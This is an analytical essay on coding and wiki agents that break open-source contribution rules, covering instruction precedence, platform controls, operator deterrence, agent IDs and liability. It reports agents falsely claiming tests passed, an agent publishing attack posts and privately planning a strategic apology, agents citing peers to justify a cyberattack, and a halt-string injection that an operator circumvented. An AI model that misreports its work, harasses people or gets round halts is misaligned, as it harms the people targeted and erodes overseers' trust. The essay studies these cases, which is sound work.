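An agent may find rules in a repository that conflict with its operator's request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. The company's own basic rules come first, followed by instructions from the people who deploy and use the model. Text returned by a tool, such as the contents of a web page or file, has no authority of its own. Under this ranking, a model should disregard an instruction that conflicts with a higher one. An agent asked to "fix this bug" can also follow a repository's rule to "run the tests before submitting", but if the rule is "do not contribute", an agent that applies the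 ranking literally will disregard it and carry on with the fix.

How much authority an agent gives a rule depends on where the project puts it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, explain that agent software passes AGENTS.md, or the equivalent CLAUDE.md, to the model as an instruction and other files as tool output. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed one coding convention and the existing code used another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway.

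In the quote condition of RepoComplianceBench, the ban was in this same privileged file, and three of the four agents still never refused. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but the file's rank alone doesn't seem to be enough to make agents comply. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents readily extend their work but resist undoing it, perhaps because their training rewards finishing a task but never declining one. This is plausible and would explain why even direct feedback rarely led to a withdrawal, but they haven't tested it. They also argue that more capable models resist more, but their comparison of two models in the same software rests on 0 withdrawals against 2, a difference they elsewhere treat as noise.

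Ordinary instructions don't always work either. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 rules from real instruction files against the changes agents then made. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules every time and 37.3% never, with few in between. Half the rules applied to three changes or fewer, so much of the evidence is thin, but the split remained when the researchers dropped the rules with the least evidence. Among the categories with enough rules to compare, rules about the development process had the lowest average compliance, at 34%, although the statistical evidence for that gap was weak. A maintainer who sees an agent follow some of the rules in a file has learned little about whether it will follow the others.

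### Posted rules look like planted instructions

Developers have good reason to train models to distrust what they read. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping that an agent will obey them and, for example, send out its operator's passwords. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines such attacks as instructions in external content that are meant to make a model "do something the user did not ask for". A project's ban on AI contributions fits this definition, because it is external text meant to stop the agent from doing what its operator wants.

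As agents get better at resisting planted instructions, posted rules may influence them less. Security tools could make this worse. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a secure design for coding agents, treats AGENTS.md as untrusted because whoever controls the repository controls the file. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for injected instructions but exempts harmless ones that the agent needs for its task. That exemption might well cover an instruction to run the tests, but presumably not a ban, since the agent doesn't need one to finish its task.

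Some community members see the resemblance too. In the discussion of *doc* (2025), a proposal to add an AGENTS.md file to Bitcoin Core, one contributor worried that the file would subvert developers' own tools and asked where the line was between this and hostile prompt injection. Enforcers have sometimes used prompt injection knowingly. The halt string that an editor tried on TomWikiAssist was an injection, and so was the robot emoji note, as its author acknowledges. The note also made a false promise, because the maintainer used the emojis to put human contributions first. Such tricks can work once or twice, but they give operators a reason to treat contribution guides as hostile text.

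Developers' documents leave some room for community rules. OpenAI allows a higher-ranking instruction to delegate authority to outside text, and wants models to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when interpreting a request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not commands, but should take that information into account and care about the interests of people it isn't working for. An agent that reads a ban has learned that the maintainers will reject its work and resent the intrusion. It could tell its operator this and ask what to do, and it would still be following only the operator's instructions.

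Anthropic also lets Claude be less wary of unverified text that asks for more caution than of text that tries to unlock behaviors. That guidance is about messages that claim to come from the operator, but the reasoning extends naturally to posted rules. A fake ban can do little worse than keep an agent from contributing. An attacker might use one to keep fixes away from a project, but it leaks no secrets. A fake verification rule could make the agent run malicious code, and *Authority Is Not a String* lists a tampered test program among the possible routes of attack. On security grounds, agents should accept bans more readily than demands to run things, but in the benchmark they did the opposite.

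### Better places for a rule

Projects have started putting their rules where agents will see them. The proposal *AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md addition to SciPy repository* argues for instructing the tools directly instead of instructing each contributor separately. One of Scientific Python's template policies includes the sentence "Autonomous agents may not contribute". According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), more than 40,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, but the format has no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed the rules.

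AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, receives many pull requests from agents. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, AutoGPT engineer Nicholas Tindle recounts that better guidelines and a whole wiki changed nothing because agents did not look for them. Instructions placed beside the relevant code worked, but AutoGPT then added so many files that they distracted the agents. The project also told agents that it would automatically close any pull request that ignored its template, and they began using the template before anyone had switched the automation on.

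A similar warning worked less well for the maintainer of Superpowers, a popular add-on for coding agents. He put it at the top of the template itself, but it helped only a little because agents working from the command line mostly never opened the template (*slop prs*, 2026). He then used a CLAUDE.md file to tell the agent that maintainers reject 94% of pull requests and that its job is to protect its "human partner" from embarrassment. This is a clever way around the conflict because it presents stopping as a service to the operator, but he doesn't report whether it worked.

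Putting the rules in a well-placed file mainly helps agents find them. When Dang and colleagues put the rules in a local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs and still broke most of the rules about AI. The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* offers model wording that forbids agents to publish or to approve their own work. The rationale is that telling a human to review doesn't stop an agent from posting, but telling the agent not to post does. This is too optimistic, since the results on refusal and handoff give little support to the claim that telling the agent works. The draft is more convincing on what to leave out of the file. An agent that writes "no third party material" in a commit message hasn't checked anything, so the message leaves the project with a false record.

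Operators could do more with less effort. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving existing code precedence over outdated documentation, and the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. An operator could add a similar sentence telling the agent to find and obey the contribution policy of any project it visits, including a ban. This would be the delegation that OpenAI describes, and it would prevent the conflict. Nobody has tested such an instruction on bans, and it depends on operators caring enough to write it.

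### Controls that do not depend on the model

The maker of the agent's software could build in the check for everyone. Yang and colleagues recommend that the software stamp each contribution with the model's name, which the software already has, so that an agent can't sign as a competitor. They also recommend an automatic message naming any clause the agent has broken. They think no check inside the software would help with bans, but their experiment doesn't establish that, because it only sent the model a message and left the decision to the model. Software can also block an action. *Authority Is Not a String* proposes this for security, with the program rejecting a forbidden command before it runs.

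Projects could record their AI policy in a standard file with a few fixed settings, such as "no AI contributions" or "a human must submit". The agent's software could read the setting and disable the command that opens a pull request, so stopping the agent would not depend on the model's compliance. This would also remove much of the security problem, because an attacker can't write instructions into a fixed setting. The check would stop agents run by careless operators, but determined operators could modify open-source agent software to get around it, as TomWikiAssist's operator apparently did to defeat the halt string.

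Platform settings work even if the agent's operator doesn't cooperate. On GitHub, a project can turn off pull requests or let only its collaborators open issues. It can also refuse to merge code until certain checks pass or a person approves. AutoGPT requires contributors to sign a licence agreement through a browser login, and closes the pull request if nobody has signed after a week. Tindle values this step because agents are currently bad at completing it, though that may change. Glama describes a bot that signed up for an outside service and configured a software build there to meet the list's requirements.

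These settings are the only measures here that reliably enforce a ban, but they also keep out people, including newcomers with a first bug fix, for whom matplotlib had set aside its easy issues. A bot that closes only AI-written pull requests would be fairer if it could recognise them, but it would often have to rely on disclosure of AI use, which agents left out in most unaided runs.

### Cues from other agents

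Agents may also learn what is acceptable from one another. In the cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, some agents justified continuing by saying that their peers were doing it too, though Anderson cautions that they may already have been inclined to cheat and used this as an excuse. If the effect is real, an agent that finds forty pull requests from other agents on a project's public list might take them as evidence that such submissions are normal, particularly if nobody has visibly closed them. This is conjecture, since no study cited here has tested it on contribution rules.

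### What an agent's apology shows

When a person apologises, others usually take it as a sign of regret and an intention to behave differently. An agent's apology is weaker evidence of both. It does show that the model could work out from its context which norm people thought it had broken and state it correctly, as MJ Rathbun's apology did. But agents in the benchmark could also state what a project wanted without having done it. Some wrote that all tests had passed when they hadn't run any.

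madewithlove, a software agency, argues on its blog that MJ Rathbun's apology was pure strategy. It quotes a note that the agent left in a hidden comment on a proposed change to one of its attack posts: "Showing instability won't further help and might be an issue in the future". The note went on to plan a big blog post asking for forgiveness. A few days after the apology, the agent published another post, in which it presented itself as a marginalised voice that people were silencing.

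The note shows more concern for appearances than for Shambaugh. But the agency assumes that the agent acted alone, whereas the operator claimed to have told it to be more professional. The agency also links the note to both the apology and the later post, so it isn't clear which one the agent was planning. Anyone who doubts that a model's warm words reveal remorse should be equally doubtful that its cold words are a confession, since both are text the model produced in a particular context.

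MJ Rathbun's next actions are better evidence, but they are mixed. The agent ended its campaign but left the attack online. Its promise to read project policies first would have lasted only if it saved the promise to a file, and no public account confirms that it did.

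## Do public responses deter the people who run agents?

MJ Rathbun's operator could have made the agent's promise to read project policies a standing instruction by adding one line to a file. Persuading an operator can therefore achieve far more than persuading an agent. But operators bear little of the harm when their agents break a community's rules. Public criticism might change that by giving them something to lose.

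### Penalty, probability and attention

Deterrence theory treats breaking a rule as a choice in which people weigh costs against benefits. In its simplest form, a sanction deters someone if

*p* × *D* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability that others will identify and penalise the offender, *D* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. Durlauf and Nagin use the same product of probability and penalty to analyse policing and prison sentences.

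An operator's gain is often just the time saved by not supervising the agent. Some operators may also enjoy the attention that a misbehaving agent attracts. If *A* is the value of that attention to the operator, the condition becomes

*p* × *D* > *G* + *A*.

The operator suffers the penalty only if somebody identifies them, but can enjoy the attention anonymously. Publicity can raise *p*, because more people look for the operator, and *D*, because more people will think badly of them if the search succeeds, but it also raises *A*.

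The numbers in this example are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Situation | Probability | Penalty | Expected penalty | Gain plus attention | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone notices | 2% | 200 | 4 | 5 + 0 | No |
| Public outcry, operator doesn't care for attention | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 5 + 0 | Yes |
| Public outcry, operator enjoys attention | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 5 + 60 | No |
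| The same operator, twice as easy to identify | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 5 + 60 | Yes |

When hardly anyone noticed the violation, the expected penalty was 4. The outcry raises it to 50, but it also raises the benefits to the operator who enjoys attention from 5 to 65, so that operator's net gain rises from 1 to 15.

In the formula, doubling the penalty would deter this operator as much as doubling the probability. Research on crime suggests that real people don't respond to the two equally. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin later refined the point in *Deterrence*, attributing the deterrent effect to the certainty of apprehension rather than the severity of the consequences that follow. Tyler (2024)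 also ranks likelihood first, speed of punishment second and severity last, and adds that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how frequently they break rules.

These findings come from studies of crime, where police make arrests and courts impose sentences, so they apply only loosely to a volunteer project. They still count against the common reaction of denouncing an unknown operator more harshly, because harsher words increase a penalty that the operator doesn't expect to face.

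A project could charge operators in advance so that it wouldn't need to identify them. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog proposed accepting pull requests from agents for a fee of about $100 in Bitcoin. Every operator whose agent submitted openly would pay, including anonymous ones. But the fee would give operators a reason to pass their agents off as human, and another commenter wondered whether a determined agent might extort the money from somebody.

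### Two operators under public criticism

MJ Rathbun's operator never gave their name. In the statement that Shambaugh published, they described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep their personal data from leaking, and switched between model providers so that no single company could see everything it did. These precautions also made the operator harder to find.

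The operator supervised the agent largely by reading its blog. They had told it to write there often so that they could follow its work without getting messages. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator therefore had no chance to stop a bad post before the public saw it.

Criticism reached the operator because the agent reported it. They told the agent to be more professional but otherwise left it running as before for six days, and never explained why. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in how the experiment would turn out to end it, which would be a large *A* in the formula. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." They also said that "the mob"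 would expect more from them. The agent's account went quiet after Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, so the pressure may have worked eventually, or they may have lost interest.

TomWikiAssist's operator, Bryan Jacobs, had more to lose because people knew who he was. Gizmodo identifies him as the chief technology officer of Covexent, an AI-powered financial firm. He told 404 Media that Wikipedia lacked important material and that he thought his agent could do a decent job of adding it.

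He apparently changed the agent's code between the two attempts to halt it, which shows that he was paying attention to the agent at the time and that he responded to a technical countermeasure by getting around it. The order of events doesn't suggest that he was defying public exposure. In The Wikipedian's account, the second attempt came promptly after the agent had named him on its talk page, so he had probably made the change before many people knew his name.

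His later comments are better evidence on the effect of naming. According to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, he told the journalism site Nieman Lab that he did not see the big deal and that Wikipedia's community was burying its head in the sand. Being named evidently didn't persuade him that the editors were right. It might still have made him more careful, since people often defend in public what they have privately decided not to do again.

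These two cases show that publicity doesn't always work quickly, and that an operator can lose their anonymity without accepting the criticism. They don't show whether naming the operator makes a difference, because the operators also differed in what their agents had done, which community objected and how much each had at stake. They also don't show whether publicity deterred anyone else, since there would be no record of a person who read about matplotlib and decided to review their own agent's posts. Both cases are known because deterrence had already failed, so they provide little evidence of how often it succeeds.

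### Naming and shaming

Naming an operator publicly is one of the few penalties a volunteer community can impose outside its own site, and a real name is harder to replace than an account. Other operators also learn that anonymity isn't guaranteed, which could raise their estimate of the chance of being identified when they decide how closely to supervise an agent.

But a public search for the operator could lead to the wrong person being named. Shambaugh had more reason than anyone to want MJ Rathbun's operator found, but he kept the clues he found about the operator's location and demographic to himself because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. This was a sound decision, since such clues fit many people and an angry crowd may settle on the first plausible one.

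Mistaken accusations hurt the people accused and also weaken deterrence. Public blame gives operators a reason to be careful only if careful people are less likely to be blamed. The more often a crowd blames the wrong person, the less protection being careful provides.

Even a correctly named person can be blamed for things that nobody has established, and stories that name a human tend to leave out the agent's part in events. Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* states as fact that a human operator directed TomWikiAssist's protests, but Jacobs had said only that he might have suggested writing about the experience.

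Crowds don't adjust the penalty to the offence. An administrator can block an account for a week, but nobody can set how long a public backlash lasts. An operator who forgot to restrict an agent's posting rights may receive the same abuse as one who set out to harass a maintainer.

Wikipedia's rules strictly forbid revealing a user's real identity, but TomWikiAssist volunteered its operator's full name. The Wikipedian asks whether any human was responsible for that disclosure, and whether it would matter if the name were false. Editors couldn't safely rely on the name, since a model can invent one or repeat one it has read. But checking it meant asking for more personal information, and the agent objected to that. The least harmful course is probably to treat such a name as an unverified tip, remove it from the public page and check it in private.

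Public naming mostly affects operators whose agents cooperate. TomWikiAssist's operator ended up in the press after the agent answered questions, while the operator of HermeneuticMind, which disclosed nothing, is still unknown. If disclosure comes to mean public shaming, as it could where projects threaten to denounce offenders, operators will learn to tell their agents to disclose nothing.

Publicity directed at an organisation can avoid most of these problems. After Ars Technica published invented quotations, Shambaugh declined to name the authors and asked the outlet for a correction and an explanation. The outlet could find out what had happened, and the reporter responsible came forward. This works less well with a hobbyist's agent because there is no editor to complain to. A community can still describe the agent's account and conduct in full, or report them to an incident database,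 without guessing who runs it.

### Making operators easier to find

If certainty matters most, communities need a dependable way to reach the operator. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes giving each agent a unique identifier that links its actions to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues describe what such an ID might contain. It would have a unique string for one instance of a system, such as a single chat session, plus attributes such as its safety certifications or a link to its past incidents. If one instance creates others to share a task, their IDs can point back to the original.

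An ID is useful only if others can trust it. The proposal lists three ways to cheat: altering a genuine ID in transit, forging an ID in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can deal with the first two, and linking the ID to the agent's output could help with the third. A username such as crabby-rathbun has none of these protections, so a hostile operator could pick a name that made another agent look responsible.

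In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe "identity binding", which means confirming the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a licence plate. Someone who sees a dangerous driver can note the number without learning the owner's name, and the authorities can look it up. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold an operator's identity and reveal it only under set conditions, much as internet providers can identify customers for a criminal investigation.

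For a community, this arrangement is much better than public naming. A maintainer could send a complaint to the intermediary, which could pass it to the operator and, in a serious case, give the operator's identity to a court. The operator would face a real chance of consequences without being exposed to public harassment. The complaint would also reach operators who don't read the thread.

IDs would not catch everyone, because some people run their own systems and nobody can easily make them attach one. MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent software but used models from several companies, each of which may have had the operator's account or payment details. Existing credentials don't readily connect those details to a post on another site because, according to the 2024 proposal, a service's access token identifies a user or device only to that service.

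The technical work is also at an early stage. *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, an October 2026 proposal, is still defining what should count as an identifier. It separates unique identifiers from partial ones, such as a version tag or a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Many agents can share a partial identifier, so knowing which model an agent runs on narrows the search very little. The proposal favors identifiers that agents can generate cryptographically without a central provider. These could show that two posts came from the same agent, but not whose agent it was unless someone also verified the operator.

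Platforms are in the best position to start. Chan and colleagues point out that people already use one account to log in to many unrelated sites, and that platforms have their own reasons to stop one person from posing as many. But some accounts identify their owners only by a pseudonym. A platform could let human contributors stay pseudonymous while requiring anyone who runs an agent to register a verified contact.

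Wikipedia's approval process for bots already works somewhat like registration. A dishonest operator can ignore it, but running an unapproved bot is itself a violation, so administrators don't have to prove that the edits were bad. This let them block TomWikiAssist without a long argument about its accuracy.

Communities needn't require registration for entry. The 2024 proposal recommends limited experiments in which services slow down systems without IDs but still admit them. For example, a software project might let an unregistered account have one pull request open at a time and allow registered operators more. This would give people a reason to register while still letting newcomers take part.

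The 2025 paper warns that collecting identities for these systems can expose people to doxxing (the hostile publication of private details) and discourage whistleblowers. A stolen ID would also make a false accusation look proven, so an intermediary would need to hear from the registered operator before revealing a name.

### Legal liability in late 2026

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026), who calls the law by its bill number, AB 316, notes that it took effect on 1 January, a few weeks before the matplotlib attack. Operators are not automatically liable under the law. They can still dispute whether their actions caused the harm, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

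Lawyers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) endorses a Stanford white paper which argues that an agent's autonomy alone is not a reason to hold nobody responsible for a harm. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that the deployer answers for it as a company answers for its human representatives. It cites a case that Air Canada lost over a discount its chatbot had promised, in which the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

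Defamation law is harder to apply to an agent than the law on broken promises. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, a plaintiff in the United States must show a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to somebody else, fault and damages. Fault depends on the defendant's state of mind, which may mean knowing the statement was false, recklessly disregarding the truth or being negligent. An operator who never read the post can plausibly deny knowing it was false, but negligence is harder to deny if the operator told the agent to answer people without asking first.

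*When AI Speaks for Itself*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, suggests that an individual might be liable for giving an agent objectives or rules that make defamation more likely. If so, MJ Rathbun's persona file would matter a good deal, although it is unclear who wrote its combative lines. PYMNTS cites another firm's view that courts will ask whether the person who deployed an agent authorised its conduct. The operator says they authorised the blog and the replies but not the attack, so a court would have to decide how much a general authorisation covers.

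HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), a commentary on the matplotlib case, distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce harmful statements. It suggests that the second may suit cases in which no human decided what to say. This seems the better approach to agents, because a court could ask whether the operator had taken reasonable care instead of searching for an intention that may never have existed. But several parties may share responsibility for a customised agent, so the approach doesn't settle who should pay.

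Court decisions so far mostly concern companies. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* covers American defamation suits, including one by Wolf River Electric, a solar company that says it lost customers after an AI falsely reported that the state attorney general was suing it. A Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, according to reports from June 2026. A summary had confused publishing companies with another business suspected of illegal practices (UTS, 2026). Google argued that it was only passing on other people's content.

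The court disagreed, partly because the summaries combine and restructure their sources, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. ASIS International reports that the court also found that free-speech protections don't cover such statements. The ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal. An essay that an agent researches and writes about a person is even less like a list of links, but a hobbyist has far less control over a model than Google has over its own product.

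Harassment by an agent could be harder to pursue where the offence depends on intent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American hacking law already has this difficulty. In the article, law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable under current law.

The bills before Congress that Stanciuc describes target developers. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they did not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. On 2 December, Rossini (2026) wrote in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remained, especially for developers. Closing those gaps would give the victim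 of an anonymous operator a company to sue, but it would do little to make the operator more careful.

The law has therefore increased the possible penalty for operators more than the chance that they will face it. A volunteer who wants to sue must first find the operator, then pay for a case with few precedents. Srinivasan argues that lawmakers should require systems for tracing agents' actions before harms force courts to improvise. Such systems would probably help maintainers more than another rule about who is liable once an operator has been found.

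### Careless, curious and malicious operators

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compared people who run agents with dog owners in MIT Technology Review. The comparison is apt because a dog acts on its own, but its owner is expected to control it. If the dog bites someone, neighbours can reasonably ask whether the owner knew it well enough to let it off the lead, without having to prove that the owner ordered the bite. The comparison fails when the owner is missing, because a dog's owner is generally nearby, while an agent's may be on another continent.

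Operators also differ in why their agents break rules. Careless operators don't want a violation and may not have imagined one. Deterrence doesn't work on people who haven't thought of the risk, but a public account of what went wrong can alert them to it. They gain little from the publicity and may only need to change a single setting to fix the problem. They are the operators most likely to respond to publicity, provided that they are watching the agent or someone can contact them.

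A curious operator wants to see what the agent will do. MJ Rathbun's operator described themselves roughly this way, though they were also careless. A long public argument with the agent may be the most interesting result such an operator has seen. A short refusal gives them less to watch, and a private message to the operator, where possible, gives them no audience. Publicity is likely to stop them only if they also expect someone to identify them.

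Public criticism is unlikely to shame an operator who set out to cause harm, and it may even help them choose what to do next. Blocking the account, removing the agent's access and involving the platform or the police don't depend on the operator's goodwill. Publicity can still be worthwhile as a warning to other potential targets.

Jacobs doesn't fit any of the three descriptions. By his own account, he was trying to improve Wikipedia and thought the community was wrong about AI. An operator like this has heard the rule and rejects it, so repeating it more forcefully is unlikely to help. Explaining the reasons for the rule might help, particularly if they concern the work volunteers must do to check an agent's edits rather than the quality of the edits. If he still disagrees, the community can enforce the block anyway.

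## Do public responses teach the people who are watching?

A public explanation may teach nothing to an operator who has heard the rule and rejects it, but other maintainers, newcomers and people who run their own agents read it too. The response can show these bystanders what the rule requires and whether the rest of the community will help enforce it. The theory of public sanctions is mostly about enforcement. The field studies mostly measure whether people follow the rules afterwards, and their evidence that explanations improve behaviour is stronger for offenders than for bystanders.

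### Why people wait for others to act

Refusing an agent's work takes effort, and one person's refusal may achieve little. If one maintainer closes unsupervised pull requests while a colleague merges them, operators can keep submitting until the colleague is on duty. Either maintainer might enforce the rule if they expected the other to.

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, model this problem in a group that has no police or courts. Two buyers, A and B, buy from the same seller in every period and pay in advance. The seller can sometimes cheat one of them, for example by sending nothing, which saves the cost of delivery. A buyer can punish the seller only by boycotting for one period, and the buyers can't meet to agree on a boycott.

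Suppose the price *P* is 10 and delivery costs the seller *c* = 5.5, so an honest sale earns 4.5. Suppose also that the seller values a profit next period at *δ* = 0.9 of the same profit now. These numbers are invented, but they meet the model's conditions. The table shows the seller's total profits over two periods.

| What happens | Profit now | Profit next period, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
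| The seller delivers to both buyers | 9 | 8.1 | 17.1 |
| The seller cheats A, and only A boycotts | 14.5 | 4.05 | 18.55 |
| The seller cheats A, and both boycott | 14.5 | 0 | 14.5 |

If only A boycotts, cheating still pays better than honesty, so A has given up a purchase for nothing. If both boycott, honesty pays better. The same is true whenever

*δP* / (1 + *δ*) < *c* < 2*δP* / (1 + 2*δ*),

which here means a delivery cost between 4.74 and 6.43.

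B has a selfish reason to join the boycott even though the seller cheated A. Suppose the goods are worth 15 to B and the seller gets a chance to cheat B in 20% of periods. If nothing deters the seller, B earns 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 per period on average. If the threat of a joint boycott deters the seller, B earns 5. Joining costs B the 2 it would have earned this period but raises its earnings from 2 to 5 in every later period. With the same discounting, joining is worth 45 to B in total, compared with 20 for staying out.

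A risks more because A has to boycott alone first and then again with B. With these numbers, boycotting is still worthwhile if A thinks there is at least a 16% chance that B will join.

These gains depend on A and B agreeing about what counts as cheating, but each has a private view that the other can't fully know. Hadfield and Weingast argue that a public set of rules can solve this problem if the rules stay stable and anyone can look up how they classify a case. A announces the rule behind the boycott, and B judges whether the same rule would protect B. If the rule covers only wrongs against A, B has no reason to help. Once both are enforcing the rule, if one buyer lets a violation pass, the other concludes that the rule is no longer worth defending, and cooperation ends.

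On this account, when a maintainer closes an agent's pull request and links to the contribution policy, the comment is useful mainly to the other maintainers, who learn which rule the refusal rests on and that somebody is applying it. A reply that only expresses irritation gives them less to support. If nobody responds, they may conclude that the policy has lapsed.

The model leaves out the tendency of bystanders to feel less responsible for responding when there are more of them, which *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) credits to the psychologists Latané and Darley. A visible reply might lead other people to help, as in the model, or to decide that someone has already dealt with the problem. The second reaction does no harm when the problem is a single pull request, because one person can close it, but it does more harm when a project needs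 all of its reviewers to refuse the same kind of submission.

### Simulations with offenders who never learn

The boycott in the market example deters the seller only if the seller foresees it, and an agent starting a fresh session may not foresee anything. But whatever the seller thinks, B watches A and learns how willing A is to enforce the rule. Some joint responses also work without deterrence. If every reviewer refuses an agent's code, the code stays out even if the agent never expected the refusal.

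*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) simulates groups in which only the members learn. The rule-breakers, called scofflaws, don't belong to the group and have no memory or plans. A scofflaw obeys a rule if the bystander is someone who punishes violations, and breaks it otherwise.

Each group had 100 members, some of whom always punished violations and some of whom never did. The simulation repeatedly paired members at random and made one the potential victim and the other the bystander. Under an "important" rule, the victim gained 1 if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 if not. Under a "silly" rule, the victim's score stayed the same either way. The researchers' real-world example of a silly rule comes from the Awá people of Brazil, whose men use dark feathers on their arrows and mock the one man who uses bright ones, although the colour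 presumably doesn't affect how an arrow flies.

Members could leave the group at any time, but they received nothing after that. Staying was therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members were punishers, and members had to estimate that share from what they saw. Punishers also gave up a small amount of their payoff in each interaction to show that they would punish.

The researchers varied the proportion of silly interactions, the cost of signalling, the true share of punishers and the members' initial beliefs about that share. They added silly interactions to the important ones instead of replacing any, so in a group where 90% of interactions were silly, members had nine silly interactions for every important one.

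In the first test, members started with well-founded beliefs, as though each had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Silly rules then had no benefit and only added to the signalling costs. As those costs rose, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often.

The researchers then made members less confident in their beliefs. Members still correctly believed that 60% of the group were punishers, but this belief was now based on the equivalent of only two observations. After meeting one non-punisher, a less confident member would lower the estimate from 60% to 40%, below the break-even point, while a confident member would lower it only to 59%. When signalling was only a small burden, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly interactions survived for 250 time steps, keeping about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when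 they survived. The extra interactions let members learn, at little risk, that most of the group punished violations.

When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner than groups with fewer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as an advantage, because members were now worse off staying.

A later paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), tests the idea on artificial agents that learn by trial and error, and its title states the result. This evidence all comes from simulated groups, whose members read each other's signals perfectly. Still, it suggests why a community might respond to an agent that has done no serious harm. Contributors rarely see how a project handles an attack on a maintainer, but they often see whether anyone objects to a badly labelled pull request, and they can infer from that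 whether the project enforces its rules.

The benefit depends on enforcement taking little effort. At a signalling cost of 0.02, a fiftieth of what the victim had at stake in an important interaction, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly even though nothing had shaken their members' beliefs. A maintainer who writes a personal reply to every agent probably has a much higher signalling cost. A standard reply takes almost no effort, but if software posts it, readers may learn only that the project once installed the software. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly ask whether silly rules would lose their value as signals if robots enforced them.

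### Posting rules before anyone breaks them

The best field experiment on stating norms tested a posted message rather than a sanction. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a test on r/science, a discussion community on Reddit that then had 13.5 million subscribers. Over 29 days, software placed the message at the top of some of 2,190 discussions and left it off the rest. The moderators changed their site's code so they couldn't see which discussions had the message. Matias then counted how many comments from first-time commenters the moderators removed.

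Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* describes a message that listed the kinds of comments moderators would remove, such as jokes and abuse, and ended "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. The message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average.

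Better compliance reduces a moderator's work, but more comments add to it. If both averages applied to the same discussions, 100 newcomer comments, with about 48 removed, would become 170, with about 66 removed. Matias acknowledges that the total number of removals may have risen. He also couldn't tell whether the message changed how people behaved or who chose to comment, because the software recorded only people who commented. A project that wants fewer bad submissions to review could therefore end up with more work, even if a larger share of submissions follow the rules.

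Newcomers read that there were 1,200 moderators, while members of the simulated groups had to work out for themselves how many people enforce the rules. Matias tested the message as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether mentioning the number of moderators made the difference.

Posting norms doesn't always help. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of several messages as they entered a replica of a social media feed. Some messages stressed what most people do or approve of. None of the seven types significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The results may differ from those on r/science because moderators backed the r/science message, or because it appeared in the discussion where people were about to write. The studies also measured different things, so their results don't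 necessarily conflict.

### Explaining a removal to the offender

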